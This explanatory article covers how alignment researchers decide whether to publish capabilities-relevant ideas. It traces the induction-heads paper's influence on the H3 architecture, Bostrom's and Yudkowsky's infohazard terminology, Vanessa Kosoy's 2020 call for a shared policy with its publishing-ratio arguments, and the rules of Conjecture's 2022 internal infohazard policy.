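# Infohazard policies and the vetting of risky ideas among alignment researchers

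## Why some alignment researchers hold ideas back

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. It sometimes produces capabilities insights, which are ideas that would make AI systems more powerful or cheaper to train. Many alignment researchers publish these ideas, as scientists in other fields would. Others keep them private or share them in confidence with a few colleagues, because they expect advanced AI to be dangerous and think that faster progress leaves less time to make it safe. A few organisations have written rules for these cases, usually called infohazard policies. Much of the debate has taken place on two websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, so the evidence is often one person's account.

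### How a safety finding fed into a faster design

The best-documented example begins in March 2022 at the AI company Anthropic, with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). The paper is a work of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network. It studies transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and components called attention heads let it use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one.

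An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If token B came after token A earlier in the text, the head makes B more likely the next time A appears. This takes two heads in different layers. The first copies into each token information about the token before it. The second uses that information to find the B that came after the earlier A, and copies B into the prediction. For example, if a text mentions Port Stanley once, the model becomes more likely to predict "Stanley" after the next "Port". The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

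Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads for safety reasons. They hoped that people who understand which structures produce a model's outputs could deal with its problems more systematically. They also noted that a model that learns from its input is harder to predict after a long text. Their evidence came from 34 transformers and more than 50,000 experiments in which they disabled single attention heads. The evidence is strong for small models, but for large ones, the claim that induction heads account for most learning from the input rests mainly on correlations.

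Nine months later, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), a mostly Stanford group, used the finding in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to investigate why state space models were worse at language than models with attention. Attention compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. State space models instead carry a running state forward through the text, and their computation grows only a little faster than the length. To diagnose their weakness at language, the researchers used two toy tasks of the kind that Olsson and colleagues had tied to learning from context. In the induction-head task, a model sees a string of tokens containing a special marker. When the marker reappears at the end, the model has to produce the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees several pairs of keys and values and has to give the value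 that belongs to one key.

| Design | Induction-head task (% correct) | Associative recall (% correct) | Perplexity on web text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 (the new layer) | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

Random guessing would score 5% on the induction-head task and 25% on associative recall. The scores on these two toy tasks are for two-layer models. The perplexities, which measure how badly a model predicts text, are for twelve-layer models with about 125 million parameters.

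From these failures Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs couldn't store the token that comes after a particular event or compare tokens across the text. They built H3 to do both. One part of the layer shifts its memory by one place at each step to hold the most recent tokens, and another can hold a value throughout the text. The layer compares tokens by multiplying the outputs of these parts with other signals from the input. A hybrid that kept only two attention layers predicted web text better than the pure transformer (a perplexity of 19.6 against 20.6), and larger hybrids generated text 2.4 times faster. The speed came from the state space design and new hardware code, while the interpretability work contributed a test that showed where the older designs failed.

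The importance of that contribution is less clear. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), the alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan identified two capabilities papers for which the induction-heads work was a core motivation, and they report that the papers' authors confirmed this. They thought interpretability research had otherwise led to very few capability gains. When a later LessWrong post, *Interpretability externalities case study*, presented H3 as a real-world example of the danger, Chan replied that he knew of no advance from interpretability that had lasted as models grew.

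That reply is somewhat weaker now, because state space layers did survive scaling. *Mamba* (2023), which introduced a newer state space design, includes the induction-heads task among its tests, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a model with 550 billion parameters, combines Mamba layers with attention. But this doesn't show that the Anthropic paper was responsible. On a related copying task, *Mamba* reports 57.0% for the H3 architecture with an older inner layer and 99.7% with the new "selective" layer in its place, so most of that gain came from a component H3 lacked. Fu and colleagues also cite a different source for associative recall, and they might have found the same weakness with that task alone. Nobody has shown what state space models would look like today if Anthropic had kept its paper private.

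People disagree about whether it is bad that interpretability research can lead to more capable models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, lists better state space models among the field's achievements, in response to critics who say interpretability never improves anything.

Some techniques directly advance both alignment and capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, which makes it better at doing what users want and easier to sell. The LessWrong post *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* counts RLHF as both an alignment and a capabilities technique, but argues that it helps a lot with the alignment a commercial product needs and not much with the kind that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. On this view, most alignment techniques to some degree both shorten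 the time left before superintelligence and improve the odds of surviving it, so it is a mistake to sort ideas into safe and dangerous.

### The word "infohazard"

The vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard, or "infohazard", as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Its catalogue includes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and idea hazards, where the general idea is dangerous even without details. For example, the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Capabilities insights are usually idea hazards, because a competent engineer who hears that a certain change to a network works can often fill in the rest. Bostrom also described attention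 hazards, in which someone raises the risk just by drawing attention to a potent idea that is already public.

The definition of an infohazard covers two kinds of information. Some information harms the person who learns it, and Bostrom's table lists spoilers as an example. Other information doesn't harm the person who learns it, and may even be useful to them, but harms everyone if enough people learn it.

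Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, objected to using "infohazard" for information that endangers society rather than the person who knows it. In *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* (July 2022), he imagined a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. Knowing it would not hurt the average person, who could sell the secret, but society would much prefer that nobody knew. His more realistic example was the DNA sequence of smallpox. He wanted to keep "infohazard" for the stranger case of information a person would rather not hear for his own sake, such as the ending of a novel he is halfway through. The word had picked up mystical connotations from that use, and he worried about attaching them to the ordinary claim that some knowledge is dangerous in many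 hands. He settled on "exfohazard" for information that is harmless to the person who knows it but dangerous if widely known.

Only some people adopted the new word, "exfohazard". Of two people who later reviewed the post, one had never come across it and thought the older term should be left to Bostrom and the biodefence specialists who already used it. The other said he used the new word a lot. LessWrong's *Information Hazards* page, an index of posts on the subject, still gives one definition for both senses, and its examples are a recipe for garage cold fusion and an idea that causes great mental harm. The index also lists the "Internal Infohazard Policy" that the AI company Conjecture published two weeks after Yudkowsky's objection, and a 2023 post in which Thane Ruthenis proposed a rule with "exfohazardous" in its title. When alignment researchers call something in their own work an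 "infohazard", they almost always mean an insight that could advance AI capabilities, not an idea that could distress the reader.

### Secrecy and openness

The basic argument for secrecy has three premises.

1. Far more people work on capabilities than on alignment. Most of the people who read a widely shared machine-learning result are therefore more interested in stronger models than in safer ones, or have careers that reward them for building stronger ones.
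2. Alignment needs more time. If it is the harder problem, an idea that speeds up both kinds of work equally can still bring dangerous AI closer while the means of controlling it remain unfinished.
3. Publication cannot be undone. Readers keep copies, archives keep more, and someone who remembers the method can rebuild it. A researcher who waits can still publish next year.

Together these reasons favour silence whenever the author is in doubt. Hobbhahn and Chan add that a few findings have large effects and most have none. Someone who has published five minor results without harm has therefore learned almost nothing about whether publishing a major one would be safe.

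They also suspect that interpretability becomes more dangerous at about the same rate as it becomes more useful. If so, it may have been harmless so far only because it doesn't work very well yet. One researcher whose opinion they collected, who signed as Lucius, thinks that detecting deception in a model would take enough understanding to write a language model roughly as good as GPT-2 by hand, with no training. Anyone who understood networks that well could probably also build much better ones.

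The weak point is the step from the first two premises to the conclusion. A commenter under Hobbhahn and Chan's post drew the opposite conclusion from the sizes of the fields. Because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities, a published result should do much more for the relative progress of interpretability. A commenter on the H3 case made a similar argument about difficulty. If there are many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add nothing, whereas a single workable approach to a problem that nobody can solve may be worth a great deal. Neither commenter claimed to have data, but their arguments show that the size of the two fields and the difficulty of their problems don't determine which field gains more from a given idea. That depends on the idea's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens if it is shared and what would have happened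 anyway. The H3 case shows that this is hard to work out even afterwards.

The argument for openness is that it improves research, because researchers check their findings more carefully when they expect readers, and readers catch what the researchers missed. Nonlinear, an organisation that set out to incubate new charities, collected summaries of writing on information hazards before starting any projects. According to several of these summaries, ideas that outsiders can't criticise tend to be bad. The benefits of secrecy are visible at once while its harms build up slowly, so a group can stay secretive long after it should have started sharing its work.

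A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post quoted the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, who thought that people underrate these downsides because they picture interpretability as a search for one big insight. If it is more like building software tools, it improves when thousands of people use the tools, complain and make small changes. He would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for a world where everyone can easily look inside their models.

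A small field also needs newcomers, who can't join work they don't know about. People without connections rarely receive privately shared documents, and academics need publications to have a career. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, told Hobbhahn and Chan that he wanted a large and thriving field and was "pretty opposed to secrecy or paralysis". He had often seen beginners worry that their first project would cause harm, but he thought a first project was very unlikely to produce good research, let alone a real capabilities advance.

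Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because a rival who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable.

James Payor took the other side in the same comment thread. He called Anthropic's work on transformer circuits great and was glad to have read it, but he expected that it was "pretty harmful to publish". He preferred to recruit people through workshops with chosen guests. When someone asked how researchers could share ideas within a trusted cluster, he answered that, for lack of anything better, he mostly meant keeping them inside a single research group. Nate Soares of MIRI said that with "magic coordination powers" he would create a large interpretability community that shared freely inside and stayed closed to the outside. Both men wanted something between full secrecy and open publication, but neither knew of an institution that provided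 it.

In 2018, MIRI made nondisclosure the default for its new research. One group's caution has limited effect, though, because a single less cautious person can publish what many others would withhold.

Any arrangement for holding ideas back therefore raises the questions of what it covers, who decides, and how anyone would learn that a decision was wrong. A rule against publishing designs for better models would have let the induction-heads paper through, since the paper contained no such design and Fu and colleagues worked out their own. The author understands the idea best but may badly want to publish it, while a reviewer or a director may be more detached but know less about it. People can argue about whether the paper should have been published because Anthropic did publish it, and Fu and colleagues said what they had taken from it for H3. If Anthropic had kept the work private, outsiders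 could not have told whether doing so had delayed better models or had only deprived the field of good safety research.

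## Vanessa Kosoy's 2020 call for a shared policy

On 21 September 2020, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, posted a call for an AI infohazard policy on the Alignment Forum. She wanted alignment researchers to debate in public what the policy should be until they agreed, or at least had a reasonable range of policies to choose from. She didn't propose a policy herself and wrote that she had no good answers.

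Kosoy thought it unreasonable to expect every researcher to work this out alone, since the decision takes technical knowledge of AI and some understanding of how research fields progress. Organisations might have had internal policies, but as far as she knew they didn't share or discuss them. She worried that groups acting sensibly on their own could end up in a bad Nash equilibrium, where no group can do better by changing only its own behaviour. For example, if every group keeps its work private because the others do, each misses out on what the others know, but none gains by sharing first.

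### What Kosoy wanted the policy to settle

Kosoy asked for criteria for publishing a result, and for good ways for unsure researchers to get advice. She also asked what a researcher should do with a dangerous result. The researcher could show it to a narrow circle, but someone would have to choose the circle. Another option was to run experiments in secret, though only some kinds of experiment may be wise. She raised the related question of what precautions to take when testing new algorithms. Researchers could restrict the test data or environments, or limit the computing power, and they could settle in advance who has to advise or decide. She expected several tiers of precautions, depending on the algorithm's estimated potential.

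Kosoy wrote that some results are worth publishing even though they bring advanced AI closer, because they improve the odds of a good outcome. She thought researchers should usually avoid starting work they couldn't publish. But she added that they sometimes see the implications only later, and that dangerous knowledge sometimes does more good than harm as long as it stays contained. She also wanted the policy to cover extreme cases because, though rare, they might matter most.

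Kosoy argued that how much researchers should keep secret depends on how close the field is to its goal. In what she called the midgame, no single group is likely to reach safe artificial general intelligence by itself, so researchers should publish most of their results for others to build on. In the endgame, one group might be able to get there alone. That group gains less from outside help, so the incentives for secrecy are stronger. It is hard to tell which stage the field has reached, and Kosoy gave no test for it. A group that overestimates its own progress will switch to secrecy too early, and that secrecy will keep outsiders from correcting the mistake.

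### Publishing by ratio

The most precise criterion in the thread came from a commenter who treated alignment and capabilities as two quantities that research adds to, each with a threshold. In this model, things go well only if alignment reaches its threshold first. The commenter assumed that any one researcher's contribution is fairly small and that nobody knows where the thresholds are. Under these assumptions, researchers should publish a result only if its ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress is higher than the ratio for all future research. Capabilities research here includes work on better chips.

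The commenter gave no derivation, but there is a short one. Suppose the rest of the world produces *r* units of alignment for each unit of capabilities, and capabilities become dangerous after another *T* units. The world then gains *rT* units of alignment before the danger arrives. If someone publishes a result worth *a* units of alignment and *c* units of capabilities, the rest of the world supplies only the remaining *T* − *c* units of capabilities, so the total gain in alignment is *r*(*T* − *c*) + *a*. Publishing therefore changes the total by *a* − *rc*, which is positive exactly when *a*/*c* is greater than *r*. Since nobody knows how much alignment is enough, any increase makes success a little more likely.

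In an example with invented numbers, the world makes 1 unit of alignment progress for every 10 units of capabilities progress, and the danger comes at 1,000 units of capabilities. The world would then gain 100 units of alignment before the danger arrives.

- A result worth 2 units of alignment and 5 of capabilities raises this to 101.5, so its author should publish.
- A result worth 1 unit of alignment and 20 of capabilities lowers it to 99, so its author should keep it private.

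The first result is worth publishing even though it adds more to capabilities than to alignment, because the rest of the world's research is much worse.

Time has no value of its own in this model. The commenter thought that research creates the problem, so an average piece of research only makes everything happen sooner and is neither good nor bad. That conflicts with the common argument for secrecy, that even a balanced speed-up does harm. Someone who thinks governments need years to prepare, whatever researchers do, should want a stricter rule.

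The model also treats each result as an addition to what everyone else will find. If a company would have found the part of a result that advances capabilities next month anyway, *c* is close to zero and the case for publishing is much stronger. So applying the rule requires estimating the result's counterfactual effect.

Kosoy accepted the rule for a single result, provided that the rest of the world's output is known and the thresholds aren't. She then described a researcher who produces one result a year. Most have a far better ratio than the rest of the world's research, but one year the ratio is only slightly better. Under the rule, the researcher should publish that result too, and Kosoy said this was a mistake.

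Another set of invented numbers shows why. The rest of the world produces 10 units of alignment and 100 of capabilities a year, a ratio of 0.10. The researcher normally adds 5 units of each, making the combined ratio 15/105, or about 0.14. The odd result would add 1.2 units of alignment and 10 of capabilities, a ratio of 0.12. If the researcher publishes it, the danger arrives 10 units of capabilities sooner. Over those 10 units, the world and the researcher together would have produced about 1.4 units of alignment, more than the 1.2 from the odd result. Publishing it therefore leaves less alignment work done before the danger arrives, because the researcher loses time in which to publish better things.

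Counting the researcher's own future work in the comparison fixes the problem. Kosoy noted that this makes the rule somewhat confusingly self-referential, since the researcher's choices about what to publish then help set the standard for those choices. For most individuals the correction is tiny. If the researcher in the example normally added 0.05 units of each kind instead of 5, the standard would only rise from 0.1000 to about 0.1004. But the correction could matter for a policy that the whole field adopts, because alignment researchers together might produce a large share of all alignment progress.

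Her other objection was that the rest of the world doesn't progress at a steady ratio. She suggested modelling its output as a random walk, in which each step is partly luck. If the average direction leads to failure, success depends on a lucky run of alignment results, and an average publication leaves fewer steps in which that run could happen.

Suppose that 100 units of capabilities remain, that they will bring 10 units of alignment on average, and that success requires 15. If the alignment total is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, the chance of success is about 16%. Now someone publishes an unrealistically large result with the average ratio of alignment to capabilities, worth 36 units of capabilities and 3.6 of alignment. The expected total is still 10, but only the alignment from the remaining 64 units of capabilities is uncertain. The standard deviation is proportional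 to the square root of the units remaining, so it falls to 4, and the chance of success falls to about 11%.

An optimist would reach the opposite conclusion by the same reasoning. If the world is on course to succeed, an average publication helps because it leaves less room for bad luck. Two researchers could therefore agree about what a result contributes and still disagree about publishing it, because one is more pessimistic about everything else.

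### A scale of danger

The longest reply came from a mathematician who had worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty. They doubted that anyone could write a comprehensive policy in advance, because it would have to list the possible kinds of result and how to handle each, and new insights are almost by definition unexpected. They thought it would be better to judge each result on its details. The one rule they considered essential was to talk to a few senior people before deciding. Otherwise, the person with the laxest standards decides for everyone. Consultation shifts that decision to the organisation with the laxest standards, which is an improvement but still leaves organisations with a reason to be defensive about sharing their work, including their safety work.

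A reply to the mathematician agreed that nothing can replace judgement about details but proposed a rule of thumb to focus it. Researchers would keep an up-to-date model of which ingredients are still missing for transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a very large scale), then rate a new result in three ways.

| Question | Least to most dangerous |
|---|---|
| How far does it go towards a missing ingredient? | relevant but clearly insufficient; possibly sufficient; plausibly a full solution |
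| How concrete is it? | abstract idea; impractical method; practical method |
| How original is it? | synthesis of ideas in the field; improvement on an idea in the field; application of an idea from outside the field; completely out of the blue |

Originality is worth rating because other people will probably find an obvious idea soon anyway. The proposal did not include a way to combine the three ratings or a threshold for withholding a result, so two people could give a result the same ratings and still disagree about what to do with it.

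The induction-heads paper would be a hard case, because a reviewer would probably have rated it low for concreteness, but it helped the designers of H3.

According to the same reply, the model behind the scale might itself be an infohazard, because an accurate list of the missing ingredients for transformative AI would be very useful to anyone trying to build it. That is a reason to keep the guidelines secret, but researchers can't easily debate or adopt guidelines they aren't allowed to read. A surprising result might also show that the list was wrong, so the scale might be least reliable for the most important results.

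### Between secrecy and publication

Kosoy argued that researchers have more choices than "full secret" and "full publish". A group can publish a paper under a pseudonym and leave it off its list of official research, or publish it under its own name without advertising it. In both cases interested people can read the work and build on it, but few others will notice. Kosoy recommended these options for results that are too risky for a big conference talk but not risky enough to justify full secrecy.

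The argument depends on how hard it is to find an idea without knowing where to look. AI research is so large that many papers get only about five citations. The mathematician pointed to the long gap between the first neural-network papers and the development of backpropagation, the standard method for training such networks. They also said their work on infra-Bayesianism could have gone months faster if a time traveller had said "the right three sentences". So if a paper is only a step or two away from something dangerous, the chance that a reader takes those steps grows mainly with the number of people working on it. If few people work on it, the authors can get to know them all and may hear when one of them comes across the dangerous part.

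That argument was more convincing in 2020 than it is today. Language models can now search and summarise papers in bulk, so obscurity probably gives less protection.

Another commenter thought that pseudonyms might backfire. A new method for detecting similarities in writing style could suddenly reveal the people behind many pseudonyms. The unmasked papers would attract extra attention because their authors had tried to hide them (the Streisand effect). This objection is weaker against publishing quietly under one's own name, since there is no hidden identity to discover. A further commenter pointed out that OpenAI had already used an intermediate option when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages.

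Kosoy's main historical example was the hydrogen bomb. In 1978 the American activist Howard Morland decided to work out and publish its design, to draw attention to the arms race. According to the Wikipedia account that Kosoy quoted, he took most of his ideas from easily accessible sources, including drawings in the *Encyclopedia Americana*. He also interviewed former Los Alamos scientists, asking questions such as "Do they still use sparkplugs?" without always knowing what the terms meant. A professor who opposed the project obtained a draft of his article for *The Progressive* magazine, and it reached the US Department of Energy, which went to court in 1979 to stop publication.

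The government's case weakened when it emerged that a students' encyclopedia had printed some of the supposedly secret material years earlier. The lawsuit to suppress Morland's article also led people to conclude that he was at least partly right, because the department normally refused to comment on leaked secrets.

The mathematician concluded from this that much of keeping a secret is making sure nobody suspects there is one, and that secrets leak in silly ways because people in a large organisation remember different things as secret. They also thought that AI ideas are easier to hide than bomb designs, because far fewer people are looking for them. They argued that the hard part of making a bomb is the hardware, since the theory is fairly simple, while the hard part of AI is knowing what to do. That is plausible for abstract theory, but training the largest models takes enormous computing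 power. An idea about training is therefore most dangerous if it reaches the few companies that can afford to use it, and they employ people to look for such ideas.

### Whether to consult the wider field

One critic objected to how Kosoy wanted to write the rules, arguing that guidelines need the involvement of the people they affect and that rules pushed from outside make researchers defensive about their work. The critic also pointed to a large existing literature on the subject, covering nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as well as AI, and recommended starting with the Bostrom paper that introduced the term "information hazard". Kosoy replied that nobody was pushing from outside, because she had meant a debate among alignment researchers about their own work. After a quick look, she thought the AI posts the critic had linked were useful but did not give concrete procedures.

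The critic accepted that individual researchers and organisations had to make their own decisions, but still objected to a small community agreeing on what to withhold from everyone else without hearing from the machine-learning researchers whose field it was discussing. Kosoy answered that she thought most of what the wider AI community did was actively harmful. That community was "precisely" the group she wanted to withhold her results from, so she was mostly uninterested in its advice on how to do so. She wasn't worried about the general public knowing them. She saw developing rules that the whole field would accept as a separate project for other people.

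Kosoy's position is consistent as long as the policy covers only what its followers do with their own ideas, since researchers don't normally need their competitors' permission to stay silent. The critic's point is stronger when an idea isn't new. Withholding an idea achieves nothing if machine-learning researchers already know it. They are the best people to ask whether they do, but asking them means revealing the idea or at least hinting at it.

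Another participant liked the aim but preferred to call the result "guidance, options, and resources". They had been "winging it" with their own posts and wanted help. They pointed out that a forum's moderators could enforce a policy on their site, but authors who disagreed would publish elsewhere. Kosoy agreed that the policy would have to be voluntary. She could imagine at most soft enforcement, in which people who pledged to follow the policy would earn some trust, and the most trusted might get to see unpublished work and take part in decisions about it.

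The most practical suggestion in the thread was a web page that would link to articles on the subject, without endorsing any one approach, and list trusted people who had offered to discuss ideas in confidence. The commenter who suggested it thought it would be helpful, uncontroversial and feasible.

Something like the first half of that page exists. Nonlinear's *We summarized the top info hazard articles* comes with a recommended reading order, and its compilers estimated that a newcomer would need one to four hours for the summaries and the most important posts. A public list of people offering confidential advice doesn't seem to have followed, although some researchers show drafts to trusted colleagues before posting. The list would have helped people who don't know whom to ask, since that arrangement works less well for them.

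Conjecture published the first detailed policy in July 2022, nearly two years after Kosoy's post. In November 2022, someone was still asking on LessWrong what the field's best infohazard policy was. One reader looking for criteria found that Conjecture's policy mostly described a process and, apart from a short list of presumed hazards, let project leaders and a coordinator judge which ideas were dangerous.

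## The rules of Conjecture's 2022 policy

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture, a London startup, with venture capital to do alignment research on a larger scale. Most of its founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, an online group that does AI research in the open, or had worked as independent researchers.

In its founding announcement of April 2022, Conjecture described its publication model as "non-disclosure-by-default" and promised an internal infohazard review of everything it shared. When a reader asked whether Leahy had changed his mind since EleutherAI, he answered that EleutherAI had never released everything, but that such an open community had limited ability to contain information. He thought a good policy should get people to share information on purpose rather than by habit, without making publishing as hard as possible. His reason was that people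 can't take information back once they share it. He said Conjecture was writing such a policy and planned to ask outside alignment researchers whether to publish each piece of work.

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published on 29 July 2022, mostly reproduces the company's internal document, without the details of its computer security. Conjecture gave three reasons for publishing it. It wanted outsiders to hold it to its own standard, because it thought that organisations training large models should be extremely careful about advancing capabilities. It expected organisations with similar policies to work together more easily, because each would know what the other could repeat. And it hoped that others would write better policies. It admitted that its reviewers had disagreed about parts of the text. Vanessa Kosoy, who had called in 2020 for a public debate about such rules, was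 among those who gave feedback.

Publishing the policy makes Conjecture only partly accountable, because outsiders can notice if the company publishes something dangerous but can't see whether it labels its projects properly or follows its own procedure. Between organisations, Conjecture relied mostly on reputation to prevent leaks. It thought the alignment field was small enough that the threat of a permanently ruined reputation would deter people.

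### What the policy covers

The policy applies to employees, interns and collaborators, and only to information that could directly advance capabilities on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It doesn't cover facts that would merely embarrass the company. Conjecture gave five examples of what staff should presume to be dangerous if it reached outsiders:

1. code that speeds up the training of neural networks;
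2. a new method for speeding it up;
3. a specific new theory from which such methods could follow;
4. the fact that Conjecture has used a published method of this kind;
5. the fact that Conjecture would like to use one.

The last two are surprising, because anyone can already read about the technique. Conjecture's reason was that they draw more attention to harmful ideas, which Bostrom called an attention hazard. Researchers publish many proposals for faster training, and nobody has time to test them all. If a competent team adopts one, its competitors learn which proposal is worth trying and don't have to test the ones that fail. Competitors can take a hint even from a team's interest in a proposal.

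How much this rule protects depends on whether outsiders are paying attention to the company's work, and a large AI company may not have cared what a new startup was trying. If employees follow it literally, the rule also stops them from asking outside engineers for help with published methods.

All five examples are about faster training. The policy would also cover a trick that made an already trained model more capable, but staff would have no example to help them recognise the danger.

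Conjecture designed the rules to prevent leaks, especially accidental ones, and left protection against spies to later policies.

### The leak arithmetic

Under the policy, Conjecture also keeps secrets from most of its own staff. It argued that trust does not scale, and supported this with a calculation. If each person keeps all the company's secrets with probability *p*, then *n* people all keep them with probability *pⁿ*. Conjecture gave the results for 30 people, and the same formula can be applied to a group of five.

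| Chance that each person keeps all secrets | Chance that all 5 do | Chance that all 30 do |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company will leak. A leak is likely if each employee has a 90% or 95% chance of keeping a secret, but if that chance is 99%, the odds are almost three to one that nobody leaks. The percentages are illustrations, and Conjecture offered no evidence about which of them describes real employees.

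Multiplying the probabilities assumes that whether one person leaks is unrelated to whether anyone else does. But colleagues learn the same habits and socialize together. Suppose a company is equally likely to have a careful culture, where each person has a 99% chance of keeping quiet, or a careless one, where the chance is 91%. The average is still 95%, but the chance that all 30 people keep quiet is about 40% instead of 21%. So the calculation probably overstates the danger for a given average, though large groups remain riskier than small ones.

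The calculation also doesn't account for time, although Conjecture noted that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years. In 2016, the physicist David Robert Grimes published a model of conspiracies that likewise starts from the number of people who know and the chance that each one talks. The Correspondent's *How long does it take for a conspiracy to come out* explains that he wanted to estimate how long a secret lasts. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping quiet each year, a group of five has a 61% chance of lasting ten years without a leak, and a group of 30 has a 5% chance.

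The main benefit of dividing people into small groups is that each leak does less damage. It doesn't necessarily make a leak less likely. Suppose a company has six secrets and 30 people, each with a 95% chance of keeping quiet. The chance that at least one secret gets out is 79%, whether everyone knows all six or the company divides people into six groups of five, with one secret each. But if a careless person gives away everything they know, an average of 4.7 secrets get out when everyone knows all six, compared with about 1.4 when the groups are separate.

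Conjecture applied its secrecy rules to whole projects and code repositories rather than single ideas, because people can keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred. It accepted that this would also restrict some harmless information.

### One project from start to finish

Under Conjecture's 2022 policy, any new project that could conceivably lead to capabilities progress was generally supposed to start as a secret. For example, a researcher studying how networks store facts might suspect that one of her findings could also shorten training. She could then ask the infohazard coordinator to set up a secret project for it. The coordinator, Leahy, was also chief executive and was the only person with access to every secret and private project. He had to accept such requests by default and give reasons if he refused.

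For every new project, the coordinator and the project lead meet to choose one of three disclosure levels. Only named individuals may know about a secret project. Members of one or more groups, such as Conjecture's staff or the staff of another alignment organisation, may know about a private project. Anyone may know about a public project. The coordinator and the lead also go through what the project covers, what already exists in writing, who knows about it and who ought to. Conjecture advised using the private level sparingly, because the boundaries of a group are vague.

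Each secret or private project needs an access document. For a secret, the document lists everyone who knows it, including the coordinator. The team moves its existing files into a folder that only those people can open, and is then supposed to discuss the project aloud where possible and write little down. Conjecture recognised that keeping a written list of who knows a secret is a small risk.

Everything related to a secret project is secret unless its members whitelist it, which means agreeing in writing that more people may know. For example, members might tell colleagues that the project concerns how networks store facts, but not that it could speed up training. Whitelisted information becomes private, not public, so nobody may post it on a forum. The coordinator must follow the same whitelist as everyone else.

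To bring in a colleague, the researcher first talks to the project lead and then tells all the current members, so that they can object. If someone objects, the coordinator decides. If nobody objects, the coordinator can still veto the colleague, but is only supposed to do so if he has private information about why adding that person is a bad idea. For instance, he might know that the colleague is about to leave for a competitor.

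Telling someone about a private project involves fewer requirements. The employee checks whether anyone else in that person's group already knows, explains the precautions and which groups have access, and then notifies others at Conjecture.

Anyone can propose a different disclosure level for a project. The hurdles depend on the direction.

| Change | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Secret to private | Agreement of every project member and the coordinator |
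| Private to public | Agreement of every project member and a strong majority of external trusted sources |
| Private or public to secret | Agreement of the coordinator and, in most cases, the project lead |
| Public to private | Conjecture advised against it |

The rules contain no direct route from secret to public, so the researcher's project would have to pass both sets of approvals. Making something secret is much easier, as it should be if publication can't be undone. The main caution is that hiding something already public might draw attention to it.

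The external trusted sources were people outside Conjecture whose approval it needed before it made private work public. Conjecture had not finished choosing them when it published the policy. In a placeholder, it said it was still contacting people and asked readers for suggestions. Those it was considering included the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth. All four had commented on the draft, but the placeholder did not list anyone who had agreed to review actual projects. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), a stand-alone copy on the company's website, omits both the placeholder and the names, though its section on violations still refers to the list of "Trusted Sources" above.

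When the policy came out, its strictest check on publication depended on reviewers whom Conjecture had not yet appointed. Conjecture also didn't define "strong majority", say how many reviewers a team had to consult, or set a deadline for their answers. A strong majority of four reviewers could reasonably mean three, but a strong majority of two would have to mean both, so either reviewer could block publication alone.

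### Secrets in conversation

Conjecture wanted its staff to be honest about having secrets. If someone asked directly, they should admit that they followed a policy of hiding some things and explain why. They shouldn't bring it up themselves, and were advised that talking about other work is usually safer than implying that an infohazard exists. Ideally, people with no need to know wouldn't know how many secret projects there were.

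In one of several situations Conjecture worked through, an employee at a conference can tell another researcher that the company has secret and private projects, even if the employee isn't on any of them. This is sensible, because if only the people on secret projects mentioned them, others could tell whom to question.

In another example, a Conjecture employee at an informal meeting hears someone describe an exciting idea that is close to a secret project, and may never get another chance to talk to them. The employee still can't discuss the project, because giving another person access takes time and Conjecture considered the delay useful. But the employee can find out how far the other person has got. This protects the secret but is awkward for the collaboration that Conjecture hoped to encourage, since the other researcher gives information and gets none back.

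An employee who lets something slip should tell the project lead and the coordinator before going back to the listeners. Asking the listeners to keep it quiet could show them which part of the conversation mattered.

The practical advice was mostly about ordinary carelessness. Google Docs keeps earlier versions of a file, so a deleted paragraph may still be readable. Staff were not supposed to tell their romantic partners about secret work, because otherwise every member of the team would have to decide whether to trust everyone else's partner. An employee who wanted to tell a partner could ask the team to add the partner to the list.

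Conjecture expected the secrecy to be hard on its employees. Most were young immigrants who spent much of their social life with colleagues and talked about work. Conjecture considered giving each person at least one project that wasn't secret, or letting a trusted friend know about a project in outline, but it promised neither. Two colleagues volunteered to listen to anyone who didn't want to take a problem to the founders. Conjecture also wanted to protect its secrets, because it believed that stressed or lonely people are more likely to reveal them.

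### Punishing leaks

Conjecture asked present and future employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeated the policy. Anyone who leaked information intentionally, including senior leaders, would be dismissed immediately. Conjecture promised to be lenient about mistakes, especially in the first few months. It wanted people to report mistakes quickly so that it could fix the rules, and they would be less willing to do so if they could lose their jobs for it.

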